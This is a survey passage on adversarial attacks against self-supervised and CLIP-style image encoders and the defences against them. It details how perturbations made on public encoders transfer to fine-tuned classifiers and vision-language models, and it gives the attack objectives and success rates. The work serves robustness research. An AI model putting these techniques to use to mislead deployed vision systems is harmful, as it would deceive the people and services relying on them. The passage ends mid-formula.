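Their PGD results do differ. With 40 steps at 0.25/255, Gupta and colleagues measured 10.9% accuracy for SimCLR and 28.2% for the supervised model, while Çağatan and colleagues measured 26.8% and 35.4%. Çağatan and colleagues' attack was evidently too weak, because it damaged SimCLR less than one step of FGSM did, and 40 steps did slightly less damage than 20. Its step size may have been too large for such a small budget. The supervised model leads SimCLR by 17 points under the stronger attack, compared with 9 under the weaker one.

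The additional encoders count against the theory that negatives cause sensitivity. MoCo v3 uses negatives and is the most robust overall, while DINO uses none and loses the most to per-image attacks. Çağatan and colleagues also measured distances within and between classes on CIFAR-10 and found no meaningful correlation with robustness. Margins may explain the difference between SimCLR and SupCon, which are otherwise very similar, but not the differences between methods that vary in many ways. Mehlman and Narayanan (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Self Supervised Learning Features*, also disagree with Gupta and colleagues, reporting that contrastive features resist perturbations better than supervised ones.

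*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* points out that most robustness research has concerned classification. The choice of encoder seems to matter less in other tasks. Çağatan and colleagues used the Pascal VOC dataset to attack systems that label every pixel of an image with the help of a frozen encoder. The systems with self-supervised encoders lost 73% to 76% of their score, and the one with a supervised encoder lost 78%.

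### White-box, query and transfer attacks

None of the classification results in the supplement uses a separate source model. Of the 18 per-image results on ImageNet, 14 come from attacks that use the target's own gradients. Four of these attacks (DI-FGSM, TI-FGSM, PI-FGSM and TAP) are designed to transfer well, but Çağatan and colleagues class them as white-box, and the results for them measure how well an encoder withstands an attack computed on itself.

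One of these attacks, TAP, pushes an image's internal features away from their clean values. It lowered the supervised model's accuracy by 7.2 points but no self-supervised model's by more than 1.5, which suggests that features learned without labels may be harder to move this way. But this is only one attack, and it did little damage to any of the models.

The other four per-image results come from query attacks, which use only the target's outputs. Square, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, reduced every model to below 5%. Pixle, which rearranges a few pixels, produced larger differences between the models. It left MoCo v3 with 31.5%, BYOL with 28.7%, the supervised model with 23.2%, DINO with 19.4% and SwAV with 17.0%. This order is close to the one under gradient-based attacks, so gradient masking probably doesn't explain why MoCo v3 and BYOL look robust.

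The queries still tailor the attack to the target model, whereas the share s of a transferred attack also depends on the source model. White-box and query results can therefore show that MoCo v3 is less sensitive than SwAV, but not that it is safer against attacks transferred from a particular source.

Universal perturbations are more relevant to transfer than per-image perturbations because they aren't tailored to one image. The supplement cites evidence that they transfer better between models. But it contains no test of one encoder's universal perturbation on another encoder, so its universal-perturbation results also measure sensitivity, not transfer.

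### Projection heads, architecture and training length

MoCo became robust only in its third version. MoCo v2 added stronger augmentation and a projection head with several layers. MoCo v3 removed the queue of stored negatives, used larger batches and added a prediction head, a small network that predicts the features of the other view. The table shows the share of clean accuracy that each ResNet-50 lost on ImageNet.

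| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Per-image attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 60.6% | 66% | 77% |
| MoCo v2 | 67.7% | 64% | 39% |
| MoCo v3, 100 epochs | 68.9% | 56% | 40% |
| MoCo v3, 1,000 epochs | 74.6% | 54% | 36% |

Almost all of the robustness gained from v1 to v2 is against universal perturbations. The short run of v3, which has nearly the same clean accuracy as v2, is more robust than v2 only against per-image attacks.

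Çağatan and colleagues credit the first improvement mainly to the projection head. A deeper head may absorb much of the pressure to spread images evenly, so the encoder's features can keep wider margins. That would fit Gupta and colleagues' theory, but no experiment separates the effect of the head from that of the stronger augmentation.

Augmentation probably has some effect on sensitivity. BYOL trained without colour distortion lost 46% of its accuracy to universal perturbations and 60% to per-image attacks, compared with 39% and 56% for standard BYOL. Reducing the batch size to 128 raised the losses by only 1 or 2 points.

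Çağatan and colleagues also suggest that the momentum encoder, the slowly changing second network, contributes to MoCo v3's robustness. This is hard to reconcile with their table, since all three versions of MoCo have a momentum encoder and MoCo v1 is the most sensitive model they tested on ImageNet. The prediction head is a better candidate because BYOL has one too, but MoCo v3 introduced larger batches at the same time, which could also explain its robustness.

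Training length has little effect. Between 100 and 800 epochs, SwAV's loss fell from 66% to 63% under per-image attacks and from 54% to 50% under universal attacks. MoCo v3 improved by similar amounts between 100 and 1,000 epochs.

The effect of architecture depends on the training method. Over all attacks, DINO lost 55% with a ResNet-50, 46% with a small vision transformer and 42% with a ViT-B, while MoCo v3 lost 46%, 61% and 51% with the same three encoders. Under per-image attacks alone, MoCo v3 lost 54% with both the ResNet-50 and the ViT-B, so the ViT-B's overall disadvantage relative to the ResNet-50 comes from the universal perturbations.

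Those results are doubtful. Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt some universal attacks designed for convolutional networks. One, ASV, left every transformer with exactly 0.10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Three versions of another, FFF, lowered the accuracy of the DINO and MoCo v3 transformers by less than a point. Neither result looks like a working attack, so per-image attacks are a safer basis for comparing architectures.

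The supplement also covers DINOv2, which was trained on more than 140 million images. White-box PGD at 1/255 cut the accuracy of its ViT-B version from 84.4% to 0.7%. In Musso and colleagues' test, PGD at 8/255 fooled a DINOv2-based detector on only 62% of images. The detector's task is easier, because it chooses between two answers rather than 1,000, but the supplement's result still makes it less likely that DINOv2's features are themselves robust and more likely that the attack on the detector was too weak.

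### What survives fine-tuning

Çağatan and colleagues tested whether an encoder's sensitivity carries over to new tasks. They adapted the eight ResNet-50s to nine smaller image datasets and correlated each model's average loss on these datasets with its loss on ImageNet.

| Adaptation | Per-image attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.93 |

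With a linear probe, the encoders that are sensitive on ImageNet are also sensitive on other datasets, as expected, since their weights haven't changed. After fine-tuning, this pattern holds for universal perturbations but not for per-image ones. The supervised model's disadvantage under per-image attacks also disappears, as it loses 47% of its accuracy while the self-supervised models lose between 45% and 51%.

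A plausible explanation is that many universal perturbations disrupt simple features such as edges and textures, which the lower layers of a network detect and fine-tuning changes little. A per-image attack uses the exact gradient for one picture, which also depends on the upper layers and the classifier. In the linear probes, two measures of how strongly the classifier amplified changes in the features together explained 56% to 85% of the variation between models in accuracy loss under FGSM. With eight models, two measures would explain about 29% by chance. After fine-tuning, the same measures explained 52% on CIFAR-10 and only 5% on CIFAR-100.

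The contrast between the two kinds of attack is less certain than the correlations suggest. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.36, and from 0.65 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.93. All nine of the supplement's fine-tuning tables also mistakenly print the same per-image results, copied from the linear-probe test on aircraft photographs. The averages beneath them don't match those results, so they presumably come from the correct data, but readers can't check them. The universal results differ from table to table.

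Even the correlation of 0.93 means only that encoders that are more sensitive than others to universal perturbations before fine-tuning tend to remain so afterwards, not that a perturbation computed on the original encoder still works on the fine-tuned one. Other researchers have built attacks on pre-trained encoders that don't depend on the later task, and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes them as a significant security risk.

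## Attacks made from public self-supervised encoders

When a developer builds a classifier on a public encoder, attackers can download the same encoder and have a copy of most of the target. Their attack then only has to work despite any tuning the developer did, rather than transfer to a different network. Attackers can also use a public encoder to attack unrelated models, but those results are much more mixed.

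### The backbone attack

Arakelyan and colleagues studied targets that share the attacker's encoder. Their backbone attack is a feature-distance attack that uses PGD to minimize the cosine similarity between the public encoder's clean and attacked features.

To see why this can fool an unknown classifier, suppose the developer freezes the encoder and adds a linear layer that gives class c the score w_c · f(x), where f is the encoder. If the attack reversed the features exactly, every score would change sign. The class with the highest score would then have the lowest, whatever weights the developer had learned. Most attacks don't get that far. In general, the label changes from y if, for some other class c,

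$$(w_c - w_y)\cdot\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big) \;>\; (w_y - w_c)\cdot f(x)$$

The right-hand side is the correct class's lead on the clean image, and the left-hand side is how much of that lead the attack removes. A large change in the features can still fail if the linear layer gives little weight to the directions of that change. A white-box attacker can avoid those directions, but the backbone attacker has to rely on a large enough change also affecting directions with more weight.

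The study covered 21 public encoders trained with nine self-supervised objectives, including SimCLR, SwAV, DINO and older tasks such as colouring grey images and solving jigsaw puzzles. Arakelyan and colleagues tuned each encoder on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a dataset of pet breeds and a dataset of flowers. They added one or three classification layers and trained either those layers alone or all the weights, which produced 352 classifiers.

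Each classifier was tested against attacks made on the other classifiers that use the same encoder. That gives about 5,300 pairs, so the paper's total of roughly 20,000 comparisons presumably includes several attacks per pair.

### What the attacker needs to know

The sources represent attackers who know different things about the target. For example, one source might match the target's dataset but not its tuning method, and another might match both. Arakelyan and colleagues measured how far each attack fell short of a white-box attack and present the main results as graphs.

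Attacks weakened most when the attacker did not know whether the developer had tuned the whole network or only the last layers. Not knowing the dataset had the second-largest effect, and not knowing the number of added layers hardly mattered. If the developer had tuned only the last layers, attacks made from tuned source models were nearly as strong as white-box attacks. These attacks were much weaker if the developer had tuned the whole network, and knowing the other tuning details then made almost no difference.

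The backbone attack did better than attacks made from nearly all the tuned sources, and it worked against both kinds of target. This may be because an attack on a tuned source also exploits quirks of that source's classifier and tuning, which the target doesn't share. The backbone attack can only exploit the encoder that the source and target both started from.

The paper also reports average success rates for each encoder, but these don't reliably show which encoder is safest. On CIFAR-100, attacks succeeded 98.1% of the time for a ResNet-50 trained on colouring and 65.9% of the time for one trained with SimCLR. The paper counts any wrong answer as a success, including those the target would have given without an attack, so the colouring encoder's rate may be higher simply because it produces worse classifiers.

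Arakelyan and colleagues conclude that the backbone attack beats strong black-box attacks. However, they compared it with Square, a query attack, and allowed Square only 10 queries per image, although they describe 1,000 or more as usual. The backbone attack is clearly better for an attacker who can send almost no queries, but the experiment can't show that it beats a query attack given the usual number of queries.

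In another test, Arakelyan and colleagues tuned two sets of classifiers from one SwAV ResNet-50, using the same recipes but different batch sizes, and attacked one set with adversarial examples made from the other. The backbone attack, which uses the untuned encoder, worked at least as well on average as these attacks. The researchers conclude that having the encoder's weights helps an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the target was made.

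That conclusion is too broad, because the attacker with the full recipe also started from the same SwAV weights. The test shows that the recipe adds little once an attacker has the encoder. Measuring how much the recipe helps by itself would require an attacker to pre-train a separate encoder.

### One perturbation for several tasks

An attack on the encoder can also damage systems that don't classify images. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) attacked DINOv2, which many developers use without changing its weights. They trained one small head to classify images and another to segment them by labeling every pixel. The segmentation score below measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is a perfect match.

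The attack lowers the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features, after subtracting the average feature vector of many images from both. Without this subtraction, a large component common to all images can dominate the similarity. The attack can target either the class token, which summarises the whole image, or the features of individual patches.

| Attack on DINOv2 (ViT-S) | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
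|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Patch features | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Through the classifier | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Through the segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2 |

An attack through one head is most effective against that head and weaker against the other. The attack on the patch features uses neither head, but it is nearly as strong on each task as the attack specialised for that task. The perturbations were small, with a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 on the 0–255 scale, although single values could change by up to 8.

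Image retrieval, here the task of finding pictures of the same building in a collection, failed almost completely under attack. On the easiest set of queries, the retrieval score fell from 82.1 to 0.6 for the smallest DINOv2 model and from 85.2 to 7.4 for the largest.

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) targets a different part of the transformer, the attention maps, which record how much each image patch draws on every other patch. The attack makes the last layer's maps overlap as little as possible with those of the clean image, so that patches draw on the wrong parts of the picture.

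At 8/255, this attack lowered the segmentation score of a small DINOv2 model from 42.0 to 0.8. Attacking the features instead lowered it to 2.6, and an attack designed for segmentation lowered it to 1.0. The same model's average error in estimating depth rose from 0.49 to 1.50, but an attack designed for depth estimation raised it to 2.60. Attacking the encoder alone is therefore sometimes less effective than attacking the whole system, even when the developer hasn't changed the encoder.

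### Does full fine-tuning protect the target?

In the tests on DINOv2, the encoder stayed frozen. Many developers also tune the encoder, often with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights in place and trains small matrices added to them. Pulfer and colleagues tuned three self-supervised encoders on ImageNet, both with LoRA and by training all the weights, then attacked the tuned models with adversarial examples made on the original encoders. The third encoder, MSN, learns by matching a partly hidden image to another view of it. The table shows accuracy under attack on ten easy ImageNet classes.

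| Encoder | Not tuned | LoRA | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

LoRA offers almost no protection, while full fine-tuning seems to prevent most of the damage. Attacks made through a classifier on the original encoder did somewhat more damage to the fully tuned MAE and MSN models, reducing their accuracy to 77.1% and 75.7%.

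In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about full fine-tuning. Their attack, DTA, also reduces the cosine similarity of features, but first finds the layers whose features it can change the most. These were the early layers in MAE, the middle ones in DINO and the last ones in AugReg, an encoder trained with labels. They tuned each encoder on ten datasets and attacked the resulting classifiers at 10/255. AdaptFormer, like LoRA, trains small added modules and leaves the original weights unchanged. The table shows the average success rate.

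| Encoder | LoRA | AdaptFormer | Fully tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg (labels) | 95.8% | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| MAE | 95.6% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| DINO | 94.3% | 95.9% | 88.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 89.9% of images against the fully tuned MAE model. Random guessing among the ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time, so the model did about as well as chance under attack.

Several differences could explain the conflict with Pulfer and colleagues' results, most obviously the size of the perturbation. If DTA changes most values by close to the permitted 10, its root-mean-square change is nearly four times as large as theirs.

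An attack's success also depends on which layer it targets. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the final features, but MAE was most vulnerable in its early layers. Zheng and colleagues ran an older attack that always targets a middle layer, and it succeeded on only 33.1% of CIFAR-10 images against the fully fine-tuned MAE model. DTA nearly tripled that rate with the same budget. So if an attack on the final layer fails, a developer can't conclude that full fine-tuning has made the model safe.

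The tuning data may matter too. Pulfer and colleagues tuned on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, which may have moved the weights further from their starting point than Zheng and colleagues' smaller datasets did. Arakelyan and colleagues also used small datasets, and they too found that an attack on the untuned encoder still worked after full fine-tuning. DINO's results fit this explanation less well. The fully tuned DINO model resisted best on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where DTA succeeded 37.1% of the time. Reading digits is very different from recognising ImageNet objects, so how much tuning changes the encoder may depend as much on the type of images as on their number.

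The success rates Zheng and colleagues report are probably somewhat higher than a real attacker would achieve. The rates include mistakes the target model makes even without an attack, and they are the best results after tuning each attack's settings. An attacker who couldn't see the target's outputs couldn't tune settings that way. Neither problem comes close to explaining the difference between 5% and 87% accuracy for MAE. Running DTA on Pulfer and colleagues' models at both perturbation sizes would show how much of that difference is due to the attack.

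When the attacker has the encoder, self-supervised encoders are about as vulnerable as supervised ones. With LoRA or AdaptFormer, attack success rates for the two types are within 1.5 points of each other. With full tuning, the success rate is 8 points lower for the DINO models than for the AugReg ones, but the attack still succeeds most of the time.

### Hardening the encoder or the tuned model

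Zheng and colleagues tested two defences. For the first, they took a transformer adversarially trained with labels on ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and fine-tuned it on other datasets. Every attack succeeded less than 30% of the time after full fine-tuning and less than 45% of the time after fine-tuning with LoRA. Clean accuracy was similar for the two, so LoRA seems to preserve more of the encoder's remaining weaknesses.

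This is the most encouraging result for a developer who has to use a public encoder, because the attacker also had the hardened encoder. But that encoder was hardened through supervised adversarial training. Zheng and colleagues didn't test one hardened without labels, such as with DeACL, so the main comparison in the earlier RoCL experiments remains unresolved for shared encoders.

The second defence started with an ordinary encoder and trained on attacked images during tuning. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues compared training on DTA examples with training on examples from PAP, an earlier attack that uses a universal perturbation. They trained with a perturbation size of 4/255 and tested with 10/255.

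| Encoder | Examples used in tuning | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under DTA | Accuracy under PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | DTA | 90.5% | 87.8% | 90.5% |
| AugReg | PAP | 97.7% | 26.3% | 97.9% |
| MAE | DTA | 96.4% | 94.5% | 93.8% |
| MAE | PAP | 96.5% | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| DINO | DTA | 89.1% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| DINO | PAP | 98.3% | 24.4% | 98.4% |

For DINO and AugReg, training on the universal perturbation (PAP) protects very well against PAP but very poorly against DTA. Training on DTA examples protects against both, but clean accuracy is 7 to 9 points lower than with PAP training. For MAE, either kind of training works.

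These results don't show how well the defended models would resist a better-prepared attacker. Both test attacks use the original encoder as their source, but an attacker could download it, repeat the defensive tuning and make attacks from the tuned copy. Attacks made from hardened models usually do much more damage to other hardened models than attacks made from ordinary models do, so a test using the tuned copy would be much more informative than more attacks made from the original weights.

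Resizing or flipping the image may also help, since Pulfer and colleagues say their perturbations don't survive such changes. But attackers can adapt by averaging the attack over transformed copies of the image, as many existing transfer methods do.

### When the target has a different encoder

Attacks made on one encoder lose most of their strength against a target built on another. Pulfer and colleagues compared 18 encoders and found that attacks rarely transferred between them at the study's usual perturbation size. Transfer was more likely between models of different sizes trained with the same method, but it still often failed.

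They then used larger perturbations, with a root-mean-square change of about 6.4, and a better attack method. The source model was iBOT, which combines DINO's training with predicting hidden image patches. The table shows the target models' accuracy under attacks on iBOT's features. SIA is a transfer attack that applies random transformations to the image.

| Attack on iBOT | MSN | MAE | DINOv2 |
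|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.5% |
| PGD | 75.1% | 49.5% | 85.5% |
| SIA | 17.9% | 13.5% | 39.2% |

DINOv2 loses 5 points to PGD but 51 points to SIA. It is still the most accurate of the three targets, as it was without an attack. Musso and colleagues also used plain PGD, so much of DINOv2's apparent resistance in their detector tests may be due to a weak attack. However, those tests involved a different task and different source models.

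### A generator trained on DINO and MAE

An attacker with no link to the target can choose whichever source model produces the most transferable attacks. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* proposes dSVA, an attack that uses both DINO and MAE. The reasoning is that DINO's features describe overall shape and MAE's describe local texture, so a perturbation that disrupts both should affect a wider range of classifiers.

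dSVA trains a generator instead of running PGD on each image. The generator is a network that takes a clean image and returns a perturbed one in a single pass. Training adjusts it so that the two encoders represent the clean and perturbed images as differently as possible, and leaves the encoders' weights unchanged.

The attack works on features inside the attention mechanism. For every patch, a transformer computes a query and a key, and compares queries with keys to decide how much attention patches pay to one another. The generator learns to minimise

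$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(k(x'),\,k(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(q(x'),\,q(x)\big)$$

where x′ is the perturbed image, k stands for DINO's keys and q for MAE's queries. The full version gives more weight to the patches that each encoder attends to most.

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images, a budget of 10/255 and 12 target classifiers with different architectures. The strongest competitor was CDA, an earlier method that trains a generator to change a classifier's output. The table shows how often each generator fooled the targets, with the average over all 12 in the last column.

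| What the generator trained against | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | MaxViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised DenseNet-169 (CDA) | 87.63% | 26.88% | 22.41% | 64.3% |
| Supervised ViT-B (CDA) | 74.32% | 62.13% | 33.09% | 75.6% |
| DINO (dSVA) | 57.59% | 33.05% | 21.27% | 65.1% |
| MAE (dSVA) | 78.07% | 47.38% | 31.85% | 66.4% |
| DINO and MAE (dSVA) | 81.70% | 59.83% | 41.29% | 79.5% |

The joint version has the highest average, but it leads the generator trained against a supervised ViT by only 3.9 points. It does worse than the supervised version on two transformers, Swin-B and PiT-B, and on PiT-B it fools 50.5% of images compared with 59.7%. Generators trained against supervised convolutional networks also do better against ResNet-50, with success rates as high as 92.5%.

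The joint version is also trained against two encoders, while each CDA generator is trained against one. With a single encoder, neither DINO nor MAE does as well on average as the supervised ViT. Some of the joint version's gain could come from using an ensemble, and training a generator against two supervised transformers would control for this.

In the paper's ablation, DINO and MAE each beat a supervised ViT when all three were used with dSVA's training procedure. This is better evidence that their features are useful to an attacker, but the procedure may suit self-supervised encoders particularly well. Its attention weighting, for example, made results worse with the supervised ViT. The procedure can also matter far more than the encoder. CDA fooled the 12 targets an average of 75.6% of the time with a supervised ViT, while BIA, another generator method, averaged 26% with the same ViT.

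Against defended models, the results depend on how strong the defence is. The joint version fooled six older adversarially trained ImageNet models 73% of the time on average, compared with 61% for CDA with the supervised ViT. Against eight more recent robust models, its success rate was only 18%, even though the budget was larger (16/255). The rate was 19% for the version trained on DINO alone and 12% for CDA with the supervised ViT.

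These low figures match earlier experiments in which source models without adversarial training did little damage to hardened targets. dSVA's DINO and MAE encoders also had no adversarial training, so an adversarially trained self-supervised encoder might be a much stronger source against the recent defences.

### Earlier attacks without the target's data

Before dSVA, Li, Wu and colleagues had already tried a self-supervised source in a harder setting, where the attacker has neither the target's architecture nor any of its training data. In *CDTA* (AAAI 2023), they trained a ResNet-50 encoder on ImageNet without labels and used it to attack classifiers of comic books, flowers, birds and food. The classifiers were trained from random weights, so they had no connection with ImageNet.

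They started with SimSiam, which learns to match two views of an image without negative pairs. They removed augmentations tied closely to colour, such as conversion to greyscale, and filtered out fine detail during training. The attack then disrupted the encoder's features at several depths. The table compares three ResNet-50 sources with a perturbation limit of 16/255, and success rates are averaged over four target architectures.

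| Target dataset | Supervised source | Ordinary SimSiam | Modified SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comic books | 67% | 26% | 84% |
| Flowers | 11% | 7% | 28% |
| Birds | 65% | 18% | 82% |
| Food | 79% | 41% | 94% |

The ordinary self-supervised encoder is the worst source on all four datasets, and the modified one is the best. Training without labels therefore doesn't by itself make an encoder a better source. Li and colleagues think the usual augmentations leave SimSiam with a poor balance between shape and texture. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had also found that strong augmentation weakened supervised sources. But the CDTA experiment changed the augmentations and the filtering together, so it doesn't show which produced the improvement.

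*Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* adds mild adversarial training to the small reconstruction networks that Li, Guo and Chen used in their no-box attack. Each network has to restore an altered image, such as one with shuffled patches, while a small perturbation makes the task harder.

With at most 20 unlabelled images per source, this change lowered the average accuracy of seven convolutional ImageNet classifiers from 43.7% to 24.8% when the task was reordering patches. The earlier method's best version, which used labels, lowered it to 29.3%. Vision transformers resisted better, keeping 43.4% accuracy under the new attack. The perturbation budget was again about 25/255, far above the usual 8/255. Springer and colleagues found that mild adversarial training helps supervised ResNet-50 sources, and this improvement suggests that it helps self-supervised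 sources too.

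## Image-text and speech encoders

Many larger systems use CLIP, which learned from images with captions, or speech encoders such as wav2vec 2.0, which learned from unlabelled recordings. Much like hardened image classifiers, hardened versions of CLIP are barely affected by attacks made using ordinary encoders but are damaged more by attacks made using other hardened encoders. In speech recognition, self-supervised pre-training seems to help the attacker.

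### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same size. Each training step takes a batch of b images with their captions. If z_j stands for the features of image j and t_j for those of its caption, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2b}\sum_{j=1}^{b}\left[\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_j,t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_j,t_k)/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_j,t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\mathrm{sim}(z_k,t_j)/\tau}}\right]$$

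The first term is low when each image is closer to its own caption than to the others, and the second is low when each caption is closer to its own image than to the others. The loss resembles SimCLR's with a caption in place of the second view, except that training also adjusts the temperature τ. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs. Captions often name the objects in a picture and so supply some of the information that class labels would, which puts CLIP between supervised and self-supervised learning.

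CLIP can classify images without a trained head, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image. Vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them, often pass the output of a frozen CLIP image encoder to a language model. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same encoder, the vision transformer ViT-L/14.

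### TeCoA and FARE

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that white-box attacks with perturbations of up to 2/255 reduced ordinary CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy on 13 datasets from 73.1% to zero. They compared two ways of fine-tuning the image encoder to prevent this.

The older method, TeCoA, which Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the image-text counterpart of supervised adversarial training. It needs class labels and uses the text features t_c of the class prompts as a fixed classifier:

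$$\min_f \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \; -\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x'),\,t_y)}}{\sum_c e^{\cos(f(x'),\,t_c)}}$$

According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of such defences, standard adversarial training ruins zero-shot classification because it breaks the match between images and text. TeCoA is designed to preserve the match by keeping the text features in the loss.

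FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues developed, needs neither labels nor text. It trains the encoder f to give an attacked image the features that the original encoder f₀ gave the clean one:

$$\min_f \sum_{x} \; \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \; \big\|f(x')-f_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

FARE resembles the second stage of DeACL, but uses one loss term instead of separate terms for clean and attacked images. The permitted values of x′ include the unperturbed image, so a low loss also keeps the clean features close to those of the original encoder.

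Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with TeCoA. Its loss uses only the prompts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so fine-tuning can distort features that matter for other classes. The loss also relies on cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. Doubling the length of every feature vector would leave the loss unchanged, but a language model that takes those vectors as input would receive quite different values.

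FARE avoids both problems by keeping the whole vector in place. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that this preserves zero-shot classification. For any text features t,

$$\big|\cos(f(x),t)-\cos(f_0(x),t)\big| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|_2},\frac{2}{\|f(x)\|_2}\right)\big\|f(x)-f_0(x)\big\|_2$$

If the original vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, its similarity to any prompt changes by at most 0.1.

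For the comparison, they fine-tuned a ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for two epochs with ten attack steps per batch, which took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP. TeCoA originally used only two attack steps and a budget of 1/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) later adopted the stronger recipe for TeCoA because it works better, so the comparison doesn't put the older method at a disadvantage. The table shows average zero-shot accuracy on the 13 datasets under two of AutoAttack's four attacks. The number after each name is the training budget.

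| Encoder | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE's clean accuracy is 7 points higher than TeCoA's at both training budgets, but its white-box robustness is sometimes better and sometimes worse. When both are trained and attacked at 4/255, TeCoA scores 44.3% on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training, and FARE scores 33.3%.

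Other researchers also find that FARE preserves more of CLIP's clean accuracy than TeCoA does. In *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which fine-tuned a smaller CLIP on captioned images, FARE beat TeCoA on ten of eleven clean scores. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that hardened CLIP encoders also did worse than ordinary CLIP, in most cases, on natural images that are unusually hard to recognise.

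### Attacks transferred between vision-language models

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested transferred attacks. They perturbed 500 photographs at 4/255 to make either OpenFlamingo or LLaVA, with its ordinary CLIP encoder, describe them wrongly. They then showed the images to the other model, both with ordinary CLIP and with a hardened encoder. The table gives CIDEr scores, which measure how closely a caption matches captions written by people. Higher scores are better and can exceed 100.

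| Encoder in the target | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, attack from LLaVA | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attack from OpenFlamingo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 79.7 | 8.3 | 115.5 | 25.5 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 73.5 | 74.7 | 98.4 | 102.5 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 79.1 | 78.0 | 109.9 | 115.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 88.3 | 93.5 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 102.4 | 108.8 |

With ordinary CLIP, the attacks transfer very well between the two systems in both directions. The systems share an encoder, so this is a grey-box attack like those that worked against image classifiers built on public encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues still find the transfer surprising because the systems have different language models.

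With a hardened encoder, the attacks do no visible damage. FARE trained at 2/255 scores highest under attack, and Schlarmann and colleagues call it the best in this test. However, it also scores highest of the four hardened encoders on clean images, and their order is the same with and without the attack. The experiment therefore shows that FARE produces better captions than TeCoA, but not that it resists transferred attacks better.

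The scores can't show small amounts of damage either. Most are higher under attack than on clean images, because the clean scores cover the full test set and the attack scores cover only the 500 photographs. The clean score on those 500 would be the right baseline.

FARE is still the better choice for users here because it reduces clean captioning scores less. At the smaller training budget, it lowers the score by 0.6 points in OpenFlamingo and 5.6 in LLaVA, compared with 6.2 and 17.1 for TeCoA. But the transfer attack used only ordinary CLIP as its source, and ordinary sources rarely do much damage to hardened image classifiers. With the same FARE encoder, LLaVA's captioning score fell to 31.0 under a white-box attack at 4/255.

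Adversarial images made using public CLIP-family encoders can also mislead commercial vision-language models. *ADVEDM* (2025) found that its attacks succeeded less often on these models than in a grey-box setting but still worked on some images.

### Universal perturbations made on many CLIP encoders

In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran PGD at 1/255 on each of four ordinary CLIP encoders with different architectures and tested the resulting images on the other three. The encoders kept most of their accuracy, and the transformers did better than the convolutional networks. Fu and colleagues call this "proxy adversarial robustness" and use one encoder's outputs to help harden another. The budget was very small and each attack came from a single source model, so the encoders may be less robust to stronger transferred attacks.

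*X-Transfer Attacks* shows how much more an attacker can do with many sources and a larger budget. The attack computes a universal perturbation, a pattern δ that changes the features of many encoders at once:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S}\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)\right]$$

Using dozens of encoders at every step would be slow, so the attack chooses a small set S of k encoders from a larger pool each time. It picks those with the highest values of

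$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

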